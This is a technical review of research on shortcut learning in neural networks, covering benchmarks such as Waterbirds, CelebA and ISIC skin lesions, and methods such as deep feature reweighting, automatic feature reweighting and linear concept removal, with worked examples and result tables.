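| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 |
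| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 |

They take the small overlap as a sign that the network has separate core and shortcut parts, but the counts are weaker evidence than they seem because the overlap is no smaller than expected by chance. Random sets of 135 and 72 neurons from the 2,048 would share about five on average, and for CelebA the figure would be about ten. A neuron chosen for predicting the bird may also respond to the background without being among the most useful neurons for predicting the background.

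In a second test, which is more informative for repair, Qiu and colleagues removed the shared neurons on Waterbirds. The bird classifier's correlation with the correct answer fell from 0.834 to 0.779, equivalent to a drop in accuracy from about 92% to 89%, while the background classifier barely changed. So a last layer can get most of the information it uses to recognise the bird from neurons that a background classifier does not need.

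In the artificial tasks, where the neurons do separate, Qiu and colleagues also measured how the last layer's weights change when they refit it on balanced data.

| Task | Mean weight before: core neurons | Mean weight before: shortcut neurons | Mean weight after: core neurons | Mean weight after: shortcut neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1.53 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Staircase | 1.38 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

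Retraining works here by shrinking the shortcut neurons' weights almost to zero. The core neurons' weights also shrink, but by much less, so on the parity task the ratio of core to shortcut weights rises from 1.6 to 57.

Qiu and colleagues doubt that core and shortcut features separate neatly in text. In MultiNLI and CivilComments, the words that form the shortcut also contribute to the sentence's meaning. Deleting "never", for example, removes the shortcut but can also change the correct label.

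### Shortcut neurons that persist

Qiu and colleagues found that whether a network discards the shortcut after learning the core feature depends on how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label. When the shortcut agreed with the label in about 60% of examples, it became harder to read from the representation as the network learned the core feature. When the correlation was strong, the shortcut stayed readable through long training, even with regularisation.

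This happens partly because the average loss still rewards some use of the shortcut, and partly because training does little to turn a shortcut neuron into anything else. Qiu and colleagues prove the second point for a neuron whose weight on every shortcut input is larger than all its core weights combined. The shortcut inputs alone determine when such a neuron switches on, and the average gradient on its core weights is then zero. The proof assumes that the core part of the network already contributes equally strongly on every example.

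*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that refitting the last layer changes how much the shortcut contributes to the output but leaves it just as readable from the features, because the feature extractor is frozen. Later fitting another last layer to the same features, on data where the correlation holds, can make the model rely on the shortcut again.

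### Deleting the shortcut from the representation

If a shortcut had its own neurons, one could delete them and then train an ordinary last layer on data in which the shortcut still correlates with the label. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) describes an attempt to do this for the backgrounds in Waterbirds, using several frozen pretrained networks. With a ResNet-50, removing selected neurons raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to only 67.7%.

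The researchers also applied a random rotation to the representation, which mixes all its entries but preserves everything that can be computed from them with a weighted sum. This test showed that the original neurons do have some special status, but the background lines up with them only partly. In DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels, the researchers found no distinct shortcut neurons.

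The researchers then used a linear autoencoder to look for better axes. It multiplies the representation by a matrix to produce three parts: one for the label, one for the background and one for everything else. A second matrix must reconstruct the original representation from these parts, which stops the method from discarding information. A penalty on statistical dependence between the parts encourages them to carry different information, and oversampling the small groups weakens the correlation between bird and background. Finally, they trained a classifier on the label part alone.

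| What the classifier uses (ResNet-50) | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| The whole representation | 60.2% |
| Selected neurons | 67.7% |
| The label part of the autoencoder | 78.7% |
| The main directions of variation in the label part | 81.7% |
| Upper bound given by the researchers | 82.9% |

The last step uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. It helps in the label part because the encoder has already shrunk the directions that carry the background. It does not help in the original representation because the main directions there usually carry the background.

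Because every step is linear, the method can only rearrange what the representation already contains. Its success means that the bird and the background were separable before it was applied, but along directions that combine several neurons, as with c + s and c − s. In RegNetY, another image network, however, the autoencoder helped little because the features were already well separated. The method also requires a background label for each training picture, and anyone with those labels could instead refit the last layer on balanced data.

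### How removal can take the core feature with it

Other methods remove a feature by projecting out the directions that covary with it, so that no linear classifier can predict it. They achieve this exactly when the transformed representation has zero covariance with the feature, the condition used in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025).

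If the core and shortcut features are correlated in the training data, this method can weaken or erase the core feature too. Suppose the representation is (c, s), where the core feature c and the shortcut s are each ±1, the classes are equally common, and the features match in 95% of examples. The covariance of the entries with s is (0.9, 1), so the method removes that direction, leaving only c − 0.9s. This equals 1.9c in minority examples but only 0.1c in majority examples, where the sign is still right but a little noise would hide it. If the features always match, the remaining quantity is c − s, which is zero for every example, so the core feature is lost along with the shortcut. On balanced data the covariance is (0, 1), and the method leaves c intact.

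*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) reports this effect in BERT. The researchers trained the model on sentence pairs without the shortcut, a pair of exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence, so removing the shortcut should have done no harm. But existing removal methods took out more of the features needed for the task as the shortcut became more strongly correlated with the label in the data used to find it.

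Holstege and colleagues developed a projection that removes the shortcut while preserving the covariance between the representation and the label. They also proved that if one then refits the last layer without regularisation, any projection that removes the same directions leads to the same predictions, just as every projection in the example leaves only c − 0.9s. The choice of projection matters when the refitting is regularised, or when the old last layer is kept, as it usually is in language models.

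### Equally well learned features of very different size

Two features can lie along separate directions and still account for very different shares of the representation's variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that Lampinen and colleagues trained to report an easy and a hard feature of binary strings. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature for about 5%. Even the neurons that carried the hard feature mostly responded more to the easy one.

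Although individual neurons mixed the two features, each feature had its own direction in the representation. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the representations predicted with a feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. They could reverse all the network's answers about the easy feature without changing any about the hard one. They could also reverse the answers about the hard feature, using smaller changes, and this affected answers about the easy feature only when the changes were extremely large.

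The unequal shares have several causes. Features that a network learns first tend to take up more variance, and it usually learns easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A hard feature can also be computed in more than one way, and each way leaves different traces in the representation. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its inputs, the gap disappeared.

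In transformers that reported several features one after another, the features reported earlier generally took up more of the variance in the representation just before the output. The researchers shuffled the order, so this was not due to how useful or difficult the features were.

These differences can mislead anyone who compares networks by their representations. A common method, representational similarity analysis, measures the distance between the representations of each pair of inputs and then correlates these distances across two networks. Three networks with two-entry representations give an example, where c is the core feature and s is the shortcut. Network A has (c, 5s), so it holds both features. Network B has (0, 5s) and holds only the shortcut, while network C has (5c, 0) and holds only the core feature.

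| What differs between two inputs | Distance in A | Distance in B | Distance in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Shortcut only | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 10.2 | 10 | 10 |

Across all pairs of the four groups, the distances in A correlate at more than 0.999 with those in B and at about −0.48 with those in C. By this measure, A is practically identical to B, which cannot tell the classes apart. Yet weights of (1, 0) recover the core feature from A without error. The core feature accounts for about 4% of the variance in A, close to the hard feature's share in the real network.

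Lampinen and colleagues found similar distortions in trained networks. When two networks each computed a pair of hard features, their representations were less similar to each other than to that of a network computing only easy features. When the researchers kept only the two main directions of variation in a network's representation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it identified the hard feature no better than chance until they kept at least four directions.

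A feature's size also affects how much a new classifier relies on it. Lampinen and colleagues fitted new classifiers to these representations, using labels that the two features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. Refitting on group-balanced data avoids this problem because the shortcut no longer predicts the label, but if some correlation remains, a shortcut that dominates the representation has an advantage.

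### Skin lesions and coloured patches

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tests whether retraining separates the features in ISIC, a dataset of skin lesion photographs that the network must classify as benign or malignant. A coloured patch stuck to the skin appears in 8,349 of the 17,881 benign pictures used and in none of the 2,513 malignant ones, so every lesion with a patch in this dataset is benign.

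The dataset had no malignant pictures with patches, so the researchers pasted patches onto 60 malignant pictures for refitting and 479 for testing. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 in the standard way, then applied deep feature reweighting.

| Group | Accuracy after standard training | Accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
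| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues emphasise the 21-point gain for malignant lesions without a patch, the group with the lowest accuracy before refitting. After refitting, benign lesions without a patch have the lowest accuracy, so the lowest group accuracy rises by only 13 points. On Waterbirds, their retrained network was more than 91% accurate on every group.

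Patches probably contributed little to the original network's errors on malignant lesions, because pasting one on did not lower accuracy. The small share of malignant pictures in the training set, 12%, may have mattered more. With the new last layer, accuracy in both classes is much higher when there is a patch. A classifier that ignored patches should not show such a difference on malignant lesions, because the researchers added those patches themselves. The new last layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, which would be a new shortcut created by the repair data.

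Le and colleagues base their conclusion on activation maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contribute to a score. In some pictures, refitting the last layer moved the emphasis from the patch to the lesion. In others, the lesion gained importance but the patch still contributed, even though the new layer gave zero weight to 96% of the neurons, compared with 65% on Waterbirds.

Maps of what single neurons respond to suggest that some neurons mix core and shortcut features. Some neurons responded to patches or to irrelevant areas such as the edge of the picture, and the refitted last layer no longer used them. Others responded only to the lesion. But some of the neurons that the new last layer still used responded to the lesion in pictures without a patch and to the patch in pictures with one. Average pooling, which blends the responses from all parts of a picture, is one possible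 cause of this mixing.

The maps are weak evidence by themselves because Le and colleagues show selected examples, do not count the mixed neurons, and acknowledge that activation maps can be inaccurate. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) later scores each neuron by how strongly it depends on the shortcut. It identifies some shortcut-only neurons and some mixed ones in convolutional networks such as ResNet, but no clear set of shortcut-only neurons in vision transformers. Removing the high-scoring neurons on ISIC raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%, or from 51% to 56% when combined with fine-tuning on balanced data.

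### What a new last layer can undo

Neurons that respond to both the core feature and the shortcut do not always prevent refitting from working, because one neuron can cancel the shortcut signal in another. Refitting only requires that some weighted sum of the neurons follow the core feature and not the shortcut.

| Arrangement | Example | Deleting neurons | Fitting a new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
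| Separate neurons | c and s | Works | Works |
| Shared neurons, different directions | c + s and c − s | Fails | Works |
| Shared neurons, nearly the same direction | c + s and c + 0.8s | Fails | Works only if there is little noise |
| A single fixed mixture | c + 2s | Fails | Fails |
| The shortcut blocks the core response | c without a patch, 0 with one | Fails | Works only if other neurons carry c |

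Noise explains the difference between the second and third rows. In the second row, adding the entries c + s and c − s cancels the shortcut and leaves 2c. In the third row, the entries are c + s and c + 0.8s, so cancelling the shortcut requires weights of (−0.8, 1) and leaves only 0.2c. If each entry has independent noise of the same size, the core signal is about nine times weaker relative to the noise in the third row than in the second. A last layer fitted to a limited number of noisy examples may do better by keeping some of the shortcut.

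The last row resembles the mixed neurons that Le and colleagues describe. If a patch suppresses a neuron's response to the lesion, the neuron gives the same output for benign and malignant lesions whenever a patch is present, and no weight on that neuron can restore the difference. Its responses to the lesion alone and the patch alone would also not sum to its response to both, unlike the additive responses seen on Waterbirds. Comparing these responses on skin pictures would test for such neurons more directly than activation maps do.

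Sometimes the damage occurs before the last layer. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on data with and without a shortcut to estimate how much each layer contributes to the loss of accuracy. The effect is spread over the whole network, with shallow layers mostly adding information about the shortcut and deep layers mostly losing information about the core feature. Refitting the last layer can reduce the weight on the shortcut, but it cannot recover core information that the deep layers have discarded.

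## Retraining the last layer on group-balanced data

When the core feature can still be decoded from a network's representation, the fix that takes the least compute is to reweight the features. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this by retraining the last layer on a small set of labelled examples in which the shortcut does not predict the label.

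### The procedure

DFR requires a training set, which may be unbalanced, and a held-out set with group labels. On the benchmarks, Kirichenko and colleagues used each dataset's validation set as the held-out set. The steps are:

1. Train the whole network on the training set in the standard way, without group labels.
2. Freeze the feature extractor, discard the last layer and compute the representation of every held-out example.
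3. Standardise each entry of the representation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Keep every example of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
5. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to these examples.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 on ten random subsets and average the resulting weights.

With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, step 5 finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

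Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here zᵢ is the standardised representation of example i, and the first sum runs over the balanced examples. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Step 3 matters because the penalty treats all weights alike. Without standardising, an entry with small values would need a larger weight to have the same effect on the score, and so would incur a larger penalty.

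The result is still an ordinary last layer. Because the score is a weighted sum, averaging the weights of ten classifiers is the same as averaging their scores. One can also include the standardisation in the layer by dividing each weight by its entry's standard deviation and adjusting the constant.

The only setting to tune is λ. Kirichenko and colleagues tried seven values from 1 to 100. For each one, they fitted the classifier on half of the held-out set and measured its worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refitted the classifier on the whole held-out set using the best value.

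### Waterbirds: 532 pictures and 2,048 weights

The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 pictures, and each of its two smallest groups has 133. A balanced subset therefore has 4 × 133 = 532 pictures. The representation has 2,048 entries, so the new last layer has almost four times as many weights as training pictures.

With so few pictures, we can learn little about the weights from a good fit. If the 532 representations are linearly independent, we can fit any set of labels, even random ones, with some weighted sum. There are also at least 1,516 independent ways to change w that leave all 532 scores unchanged but alter the scores of new pictures. The penalty determines which of these solutions we get.

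It does so by keeping out entries that contribute too little. With the other weights fixed, the weight on entry j stays at zero unless

|Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) yᵢ zᵢⱼ| > λ

where pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If all weights are zero, every pᵢ is 0.5, and the left side is about 266 times the correlation between the entry and the label. An entry unrelated to the species will typically have a correlation of about 0.04 in 532 pictures by chance, which makes the left side about 11. A λ of 1 would let it in. A λ of 100 would let in only entries with a correlation above 0.38. As the fit improves, the factors 1 − pᵢ shrink, and the remaining entries need a stronger correlation to enter.

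Kirichenko and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA without the penalty, and 92.9% and 88.3% with it. The gain was larger on Waterbirds, which fits this explanation because Waterbirds has the smaller balanced set.

Averaging also compensates for the data that balancing discards. On Waterbirds, each subset contains all 266 waterbirds but only 28% of the landbirds, while ten random subsets together cover about 97% of the landbirds. On CelebA, the smallest validation group is the 182 blond men, so each subset has 728 of the 19,867 pictures and includes only about 2% of the people who are not blond. One such sample can easily be unrepresentative, which probably explains why averaging helped more on CelebA. A single classifier reached about 85%, an average of three reached 88.6%, and further subsets added little.

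### Results on four benchmarks

The table compares standard training, DFR and group DRO. "Average" is the mean accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Standard training: worst group | DFR: worst group | Group DRO: worst group | Standard training: average | DFR: average | Group DRO: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
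| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 88.9% |

On Waterbirds, errors in the worst group fall from one picture in four to one in fourteen, for an accuracy of 92.9%. A whole network reached about the same accuracy, 91.9%, when the background was uninformative throughout training. The CivilComments figures are lower than in the earlier comparison of features from standard training and group DRO because here they are for the worst of 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of label and identity mentioned, instead of the worst of four.

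DFR and group DRO are close on every dataset except MultiNLI, where group DRO leads by three points. But group DRO requires a group label for every training example. For CelebA, DFR uses only the validation set's 19,867 group labels, while group DRO needs another 162,770 for the training set. Group DRO also requires training the whole network several times to find good settings, whereas DFR computes the representations once and fits small classifiers to them.

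A fairer comparison is with Spread Spurious Attribute, a 2022 method that has access to the same labels as DFR. It uses the labelled validation examples to guess the groups of the training examples. Its worst-group accuracies, in the order of the table, are 89.0%, 89.8%, 76.6% and 69.9%, so each method does better on two datasets.

### The cost in average accuracy

DFR lowers average accuracy by 3.9 points on Waterbirds, 4.0 on CelebA, 0.7 on MultiNLI and 4.9 on CivilComments. These averages are calculated as if the shortcut predicted the correct label as often as it did in training, so a classifier that ignores the shortcut loses useful information.

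On CelebA, blond men make up less than 1% of the training data, so even a large improvement for them hardly raises average accuracy. For every 1,000 people sampled in the same proportions as the training data, the new last layer gets about 4 more blond men right and about 44 more of the other people wrong. Whether that is a good trade depends on where the classifier will be used and which errors matter most.

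Some of the loss in average accuracy may come from class balance rather than the shortcut, because balancing the groups also balances the classes. Blond people are 15% of the CelebA training set but 50% of the balanced set, so the new last layer will tend to predict "blond" too often for the original population. The pattern across datasets fits this explanation. Accuracy falls by less than a point on MultiNLI, which has equal classes from the start, and by four or five points on the other three datasets, where the rarer class makes up between 11% and 23% of the data. But MultiNLI also gained least from DFR, so its small loss could reflect a smaller change in the classifier. If class balance is responsible, adjusting the constant b to the true class frequencies should recover some average accuracy but lower accuracy on groups in the rarer class.

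### Why the data must be new

DFR works less well when the balanced examples come from the training set, because the feature extractor represents examples it was trained on differently from new ones. The gap in accuracy is largest on CivilComments, where retraining on balanced training comments raises worst-group accuracy by 2.4 points, to 58.0%, compared with 14.5 points for held-out comments.

To check this explanation, Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the Waterbirds representations along their two main directions of variation. The minority groups covered the same region in the held-out and test sets but were distributed differently in the training set.

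The number of examples cannot explain the difference on CelebA. The training set contains 1,387 blond men, enough for a balanced set of 5,548 pictures. That is almost eight times as many as the validation set provides, yet the result was 7.6 points worse.

### Why only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether retraining other layers on the balanced set, as well as the last layer, would help more than retraining the last layer alone. They reset different parts of the network to random weights and retrained them on the balanced validation images.

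| Layers retrained from random weights | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

A few hundred pictures are enough to choose among existing features but far too few to learn from pixels what a waterbird looks like. Retraining more layers discards more of what the network learned from larger datasets. The network in the last row keeps none of it, so about 25 million weights have to be fitted to 532 pictures. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is below 50% because a classifier with overall accuracy close to chance will usually score below chance on at least one of the four groups. Accuracy falls less on CelebA, presumably because hair colour is easier to learn than the differences between birds.

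Retraining every layer is much less harmful if the network starts from its pretrained weights. When Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a whole ImageNet-pretrained network on only the balanced images, it reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. The drop to 35.6% therefore comes mainly from discarding the features. DFR is still about four points better on both datasets, and its extractor had the advantage of training on the full training set.

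### Earlier forms of the idea

Last-layer retraining was first used to improve performance on rare classes. In 2019, Bingyi Kang and others studied "long-tailed" image datasets, in which a few classes have many examples and most have few. They found that ordinary training on the unbalanced data could produce a good representation, and that adjusting only the classifier was enough to get strong results on the rare classes.

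One of their methods, classifier re-training, refits the last layer on examples drawn equally often from every class. Another, learnable weight scaling, learns only a single multiplier for each class's existing weights. Classifier re-training is still a baseline in that field. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) combines it with a training loss that accounts for class frequencies, and finds that balanced retraining still improves accuracy on the rare classes.

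However, balancing classes does not remove a shortcut. Sampling waterbirds and landbirds equally often from the Waterbirds training set still leaves about 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so the background remains as good a cue as before.

In *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation* (2021), Menon, Rawat and Kumar studied subgroups rather than classes. They asked whether a large network's poor results on rare subgroups came from its representation or its classification layer, and tested two corrections on Waterbirds and CelebA. The first froze the representation and refit the classifier after removing some examples from the dominant subgroups.

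Their second correction keeps the old classifier but changes the score at which it switches between classes, with a separate threshold for each value of the shortcut. For example, if the two-entry classifier with score c + 2s has a threshold of 2 when s is +1 and −2 when s is −1, its answer depends only on the sign of c, and it classifies all four groups correctly. Unlike a retrained last layer, this correction requires knowing the shortcut's value for every new example, such as the background of every new photograph.

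Both corrections were competitive with methods that change the training. Menon and colleagues also found that larger models could have lower worst-group error once corrected. In 2020, Shiori Sagawa and others had found that larger models could have higher worst-group error without such a correction. If larger networks had worse features for the rare groups, refitting the classifier should not have reversed the trend.

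The details of the refitting mattered a great deal. While developing DFR, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the two methods of Kang and his coauthors with several variants.

| Method | Source of the examples | How the examples are balanced | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable weight scaling | Training set | Draw classes equally often | 40.0% | 35.6% |
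| Classifier re-training | Training set | Draw classes equally often | 74.5% | 52.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Training set | Draw groups equally often | 76.5% | 56.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | Draw groups equally often | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| DFR | Training set | Cut groups to equal size | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| DFR | Validation set | Cut groups to equal size | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Drawing groups equally often and cutting them to equal size give results that differ by more than 20 points on the CelebA validation set. In the first method, the classifier trains on every example, and each of the 182 blond men appears about 47 times as often as each of the 8,535 women who are not blond. The classifier can still memorise those few men and use gender to classify everyone else. Once every group has 182 people, using gender no longer reduces how much it has to memorise.

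The comparison does not fully isolate this step, because only the DFR rows include the L1 penalty and the averaging. On Waterbirds, the penalty and averaging may account for the whole difference, since DFR without the penalty scored 87.7%, less than the 89.2% from drawing groups equally often. The Waterbirds validation set is also much closer to balanced than CelebA's. On CelebA, DFR without the penalty still scored 86.0%, so cutting the groups to equal size probably explains most of the gain there.

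### The need for group labels

The main objection to DFR is that someone must already know the shortcut and label it. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes DFR as very simple and very effective, but raises three problems. It is unclear where the group labels would come from. Even with labels, the minority groups may contain too few examples to represent their variety. Each additional shortcut also divides the data into smaller groups.

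Kirichenko and colleagues answer the first point by saying that nearly all competing methods need group labels too. Just Train Twice, for example, looks for likely minority examples in the training set without group labels, but its users choose its settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with such labels should use them to improve the model as well as to tune it.

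This is a good defence of the benchmark comparisons, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know which shortcut the network uses. The makers of Waterbirds inserted the shortcut themselves, so they already had labels for it, but a hospital that hasn't noticed a marker in its X-rays has no labels for that marker. Balancing a dataset for one known shortcut may also leave another intact.

The other two problems both shrink the balanced set. If the Waterbirds validation set had the same proportions as the training set, its 1,199 pictures would include only about 14 waterbirds on land, instead of 133, and DFR would have 56 balanced pictures instead of 532. If there were two independent shortcuts, each right 95% of the time, both would be wrong in only 0.25% of examples, or about 3 of the 1,199 pictures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*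 (2026) warns that the balanced set can become very small when data are scarce and the shortcut is strong.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) used a version of Waterbirds that comes close to this situation in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. The smallest group in their validation set has 13 pictures, so each balanced subset has 52. They tested whether DFR improves when whitening replaces standardisation. Whitening rescales the representation along its main directions of variation so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

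Their reason concerns the penalty. They used an L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights. Let v_k be the weight on direction k after rescaling that direction to unit variance. Without whitening, the penalty is

τ Σ_k v_k² / variance_k

where τ is the penalty's strength. Using a direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore costs a hundred times as much. If the shortcut takes up more of the variance than the core feature, as easy features often do, the penalty favours the shortcut. Standardising the entries one at a time doesn't solve this, because correlated entries can still add up to a direction with a large variance. Whitening makes all directions equally expensive.

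Whitening improved DFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds compared with both standardised and unprocessed representations, but made no statistically significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. One possible reason is that those datasets have much larger balanced sets, so the penalty has less influence on the weights relative to the data. But Holstege and colleagues did not vary the size of the balanced set, and they suggest instead that the classifiers for the other datasets relied little on high-variance directions even without whitening.

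Another way to deal with small groups is to generate the missing examples. *SAGE* (2026) applies DFR, which retrains only the last layer, to a synthetic set of pictures that better covers rare combinations of class and shortcut. This raised worst-group accuracy without a large loss of average accuracy. However, synthetic pictures may introduce cues of their own, as the pasted patches seem to have done in the skin-lesion experiment.

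### DFR in comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still rank DFR among the best methods that retrain the last layer. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that it "still performs the best" of these methods, and Holstege and colleagues count it among three that are state-of-the-art.

*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) uses the same sort of balanced set, but also changes how a convolutional network combines features from different parts of the picture just before the last layer. On six benchmarks, it had higher minority-group accuracy than DFR, group DRO and several other methods. To keep the comparison fair, the paper added the balanced set to the training data of methods that do not normally use it. The result suggests that refitting the last layer does not always get everything useful out of the layers below, although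 the method's own developers ran the comparison.

Hill and colleagues also examined why refitting helps. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of that of the majority groups, separately in the network's training data and in the held-out data. They kept the total amount of data in each stage constant. Refitting tended to improve worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it lowered accuracy when the held-out set was less balanced. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the balance of the new data, and fitting a new last layer does little by itself.

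On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing an earlier finding that the best mixture for MultiNLI contains more majority than minority examples. DFR's three-point deficit against group DRO on that dataset may therefore come partly from using equal group sizes, and a different mixture might reduce it without changing the features.

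Hill and colleagues expect DFR to be an approximate upper limit for last-layer methods without group labels, because the gain depends on balance and those methods can only balance the groups indirectly.

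## Retraining the last layer without group labels

Building a group-balanced set requires group labels, but most datasets have only class labels. Collecting more data doesn't solve this. In a new random sample with the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, about 5% of the pictures would show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, but the class labels alone wouldn't identify them.

The trained network can help to find minority examples. If it relies on the background, its errors on new pictures will mostly be waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Several methods use clues like this to give likely minority examples more influence on the new last layer.

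### Weighting examples by the network's errors

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network in the standard way on a random 80% of the training set. They then freeze the feature extractor and retrain the last layer on the other 20%, giving example i a weight proportional to

β exp(−γ pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the first network gives the correct class, and γ controls how strongly the example weights favour badly predicted examples. The factor β is 1 divided by the number of held-out examples in the same class, which prevents a common class from dominating. A penalty on the distance between the new and old last-layer weights limits the loss of accuracy on majority groups. The method is called automatic feature reweighting (AFR).

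Suppose γ is 4 and the two classes are equally common, so β is the same for every example. The network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 on minority examples and 0.95 on majority examples.

| Group | Share of examples | p | exp(−4p) | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 5% | 0.1 | 0.670 | 61% |
| Majority | 95% | 0.95 | 0.022 | 39% |

Each minority example now counts about 30 times as much as a majority example. A γ of about 3.5 would give the two groups equal weight. Weighting examples unequally reduces the effective sample size, which is usually calculated as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,000 examples weighted as in the table, the effective sample size is about 131.

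The examples must be new to the network. A standard network eventually fits nearly all its training examples, so p would be close to 1 in every group and the weights would hardly differ. Just Train Twice avoids this problem by stopping its first network's training early, but then has to train a second whole network. On average, it took about three times as long as standard training, while AFR took 6% longer.

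On Waterbirds, setting γ to 4.4 gives each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight, whereas each group makes up between 1% and 73% of the training images. The table compares worst-group accuracies, including on a chest X-ray task where the network must detect pneumonia and the shortcut is the source of the image.

| Dataset | Standard training | Just Train Twice | AFR | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
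| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 90.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 82.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 4.4% | 52.3% | 56.0% | 59.8% |

AFR closes at least four fifths of the gap between standard training and DFR on every dataset. It still uses some group labels, because its developers chose the penalty strength, the stopping point and γ by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. But on Waterbirds, five labelled pictures were enough for nearly the full gain, whereas DFR fitted to the same five did worse than standard training. The choice of γ also matters little on Waterbirds, since every value they tried from 0 to 30 improved on standard training.

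This approach has a limit on CelebA. The network often fails on blond women as well as blond men, and there are about 16 times as many blond women. Raising γ therefore gives most of the extra weight to blond women and lowers accuracy for people who are not blond. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues trained a small neural network to find the best possible weights from the first network's predictions and the correct class. Even those weights could not balance the groups, because a blond man and a blond woman with the same prediction must get the same weight. With group-balanced weights, retraining the last layer on the same data reached about 86%.

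### Balancing the classes instead of the groups

A simpler method uses only the class labels. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) retrained the last layer on half of each validation set, sampling every class equally often. They compared this with retraining on the same data without balancing, and with their own version of DFR, which samples every group equally often. The first two columns of the table are calculated from the group sizes in the validation sets, and the others give worst-group accuracy.

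| Dataset | Smallest group's share of the held-out data | Smallest group's share after balancing classes | No balancing | Balanced classes | Balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11% | 25% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CivilComments | 4.7% | 19% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 3% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 0.7% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

Balancing the classes works almost as well as balancing the groups when it makes the groups roughly equal too. In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so balancing the classes makes the groups equal. In CivilComments, toxic comments are rare but fairly evenly split between those that mention a listed identity and those that do not. The CivilComments figures use the four-group version of the dataset, so they are higher than AFR's. In CelebA, by contrast,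 only 6% of the blond people are men, so blond men remain rare after class balancing. The MultiNLI classes were already equal, so balancing them changes nothing.

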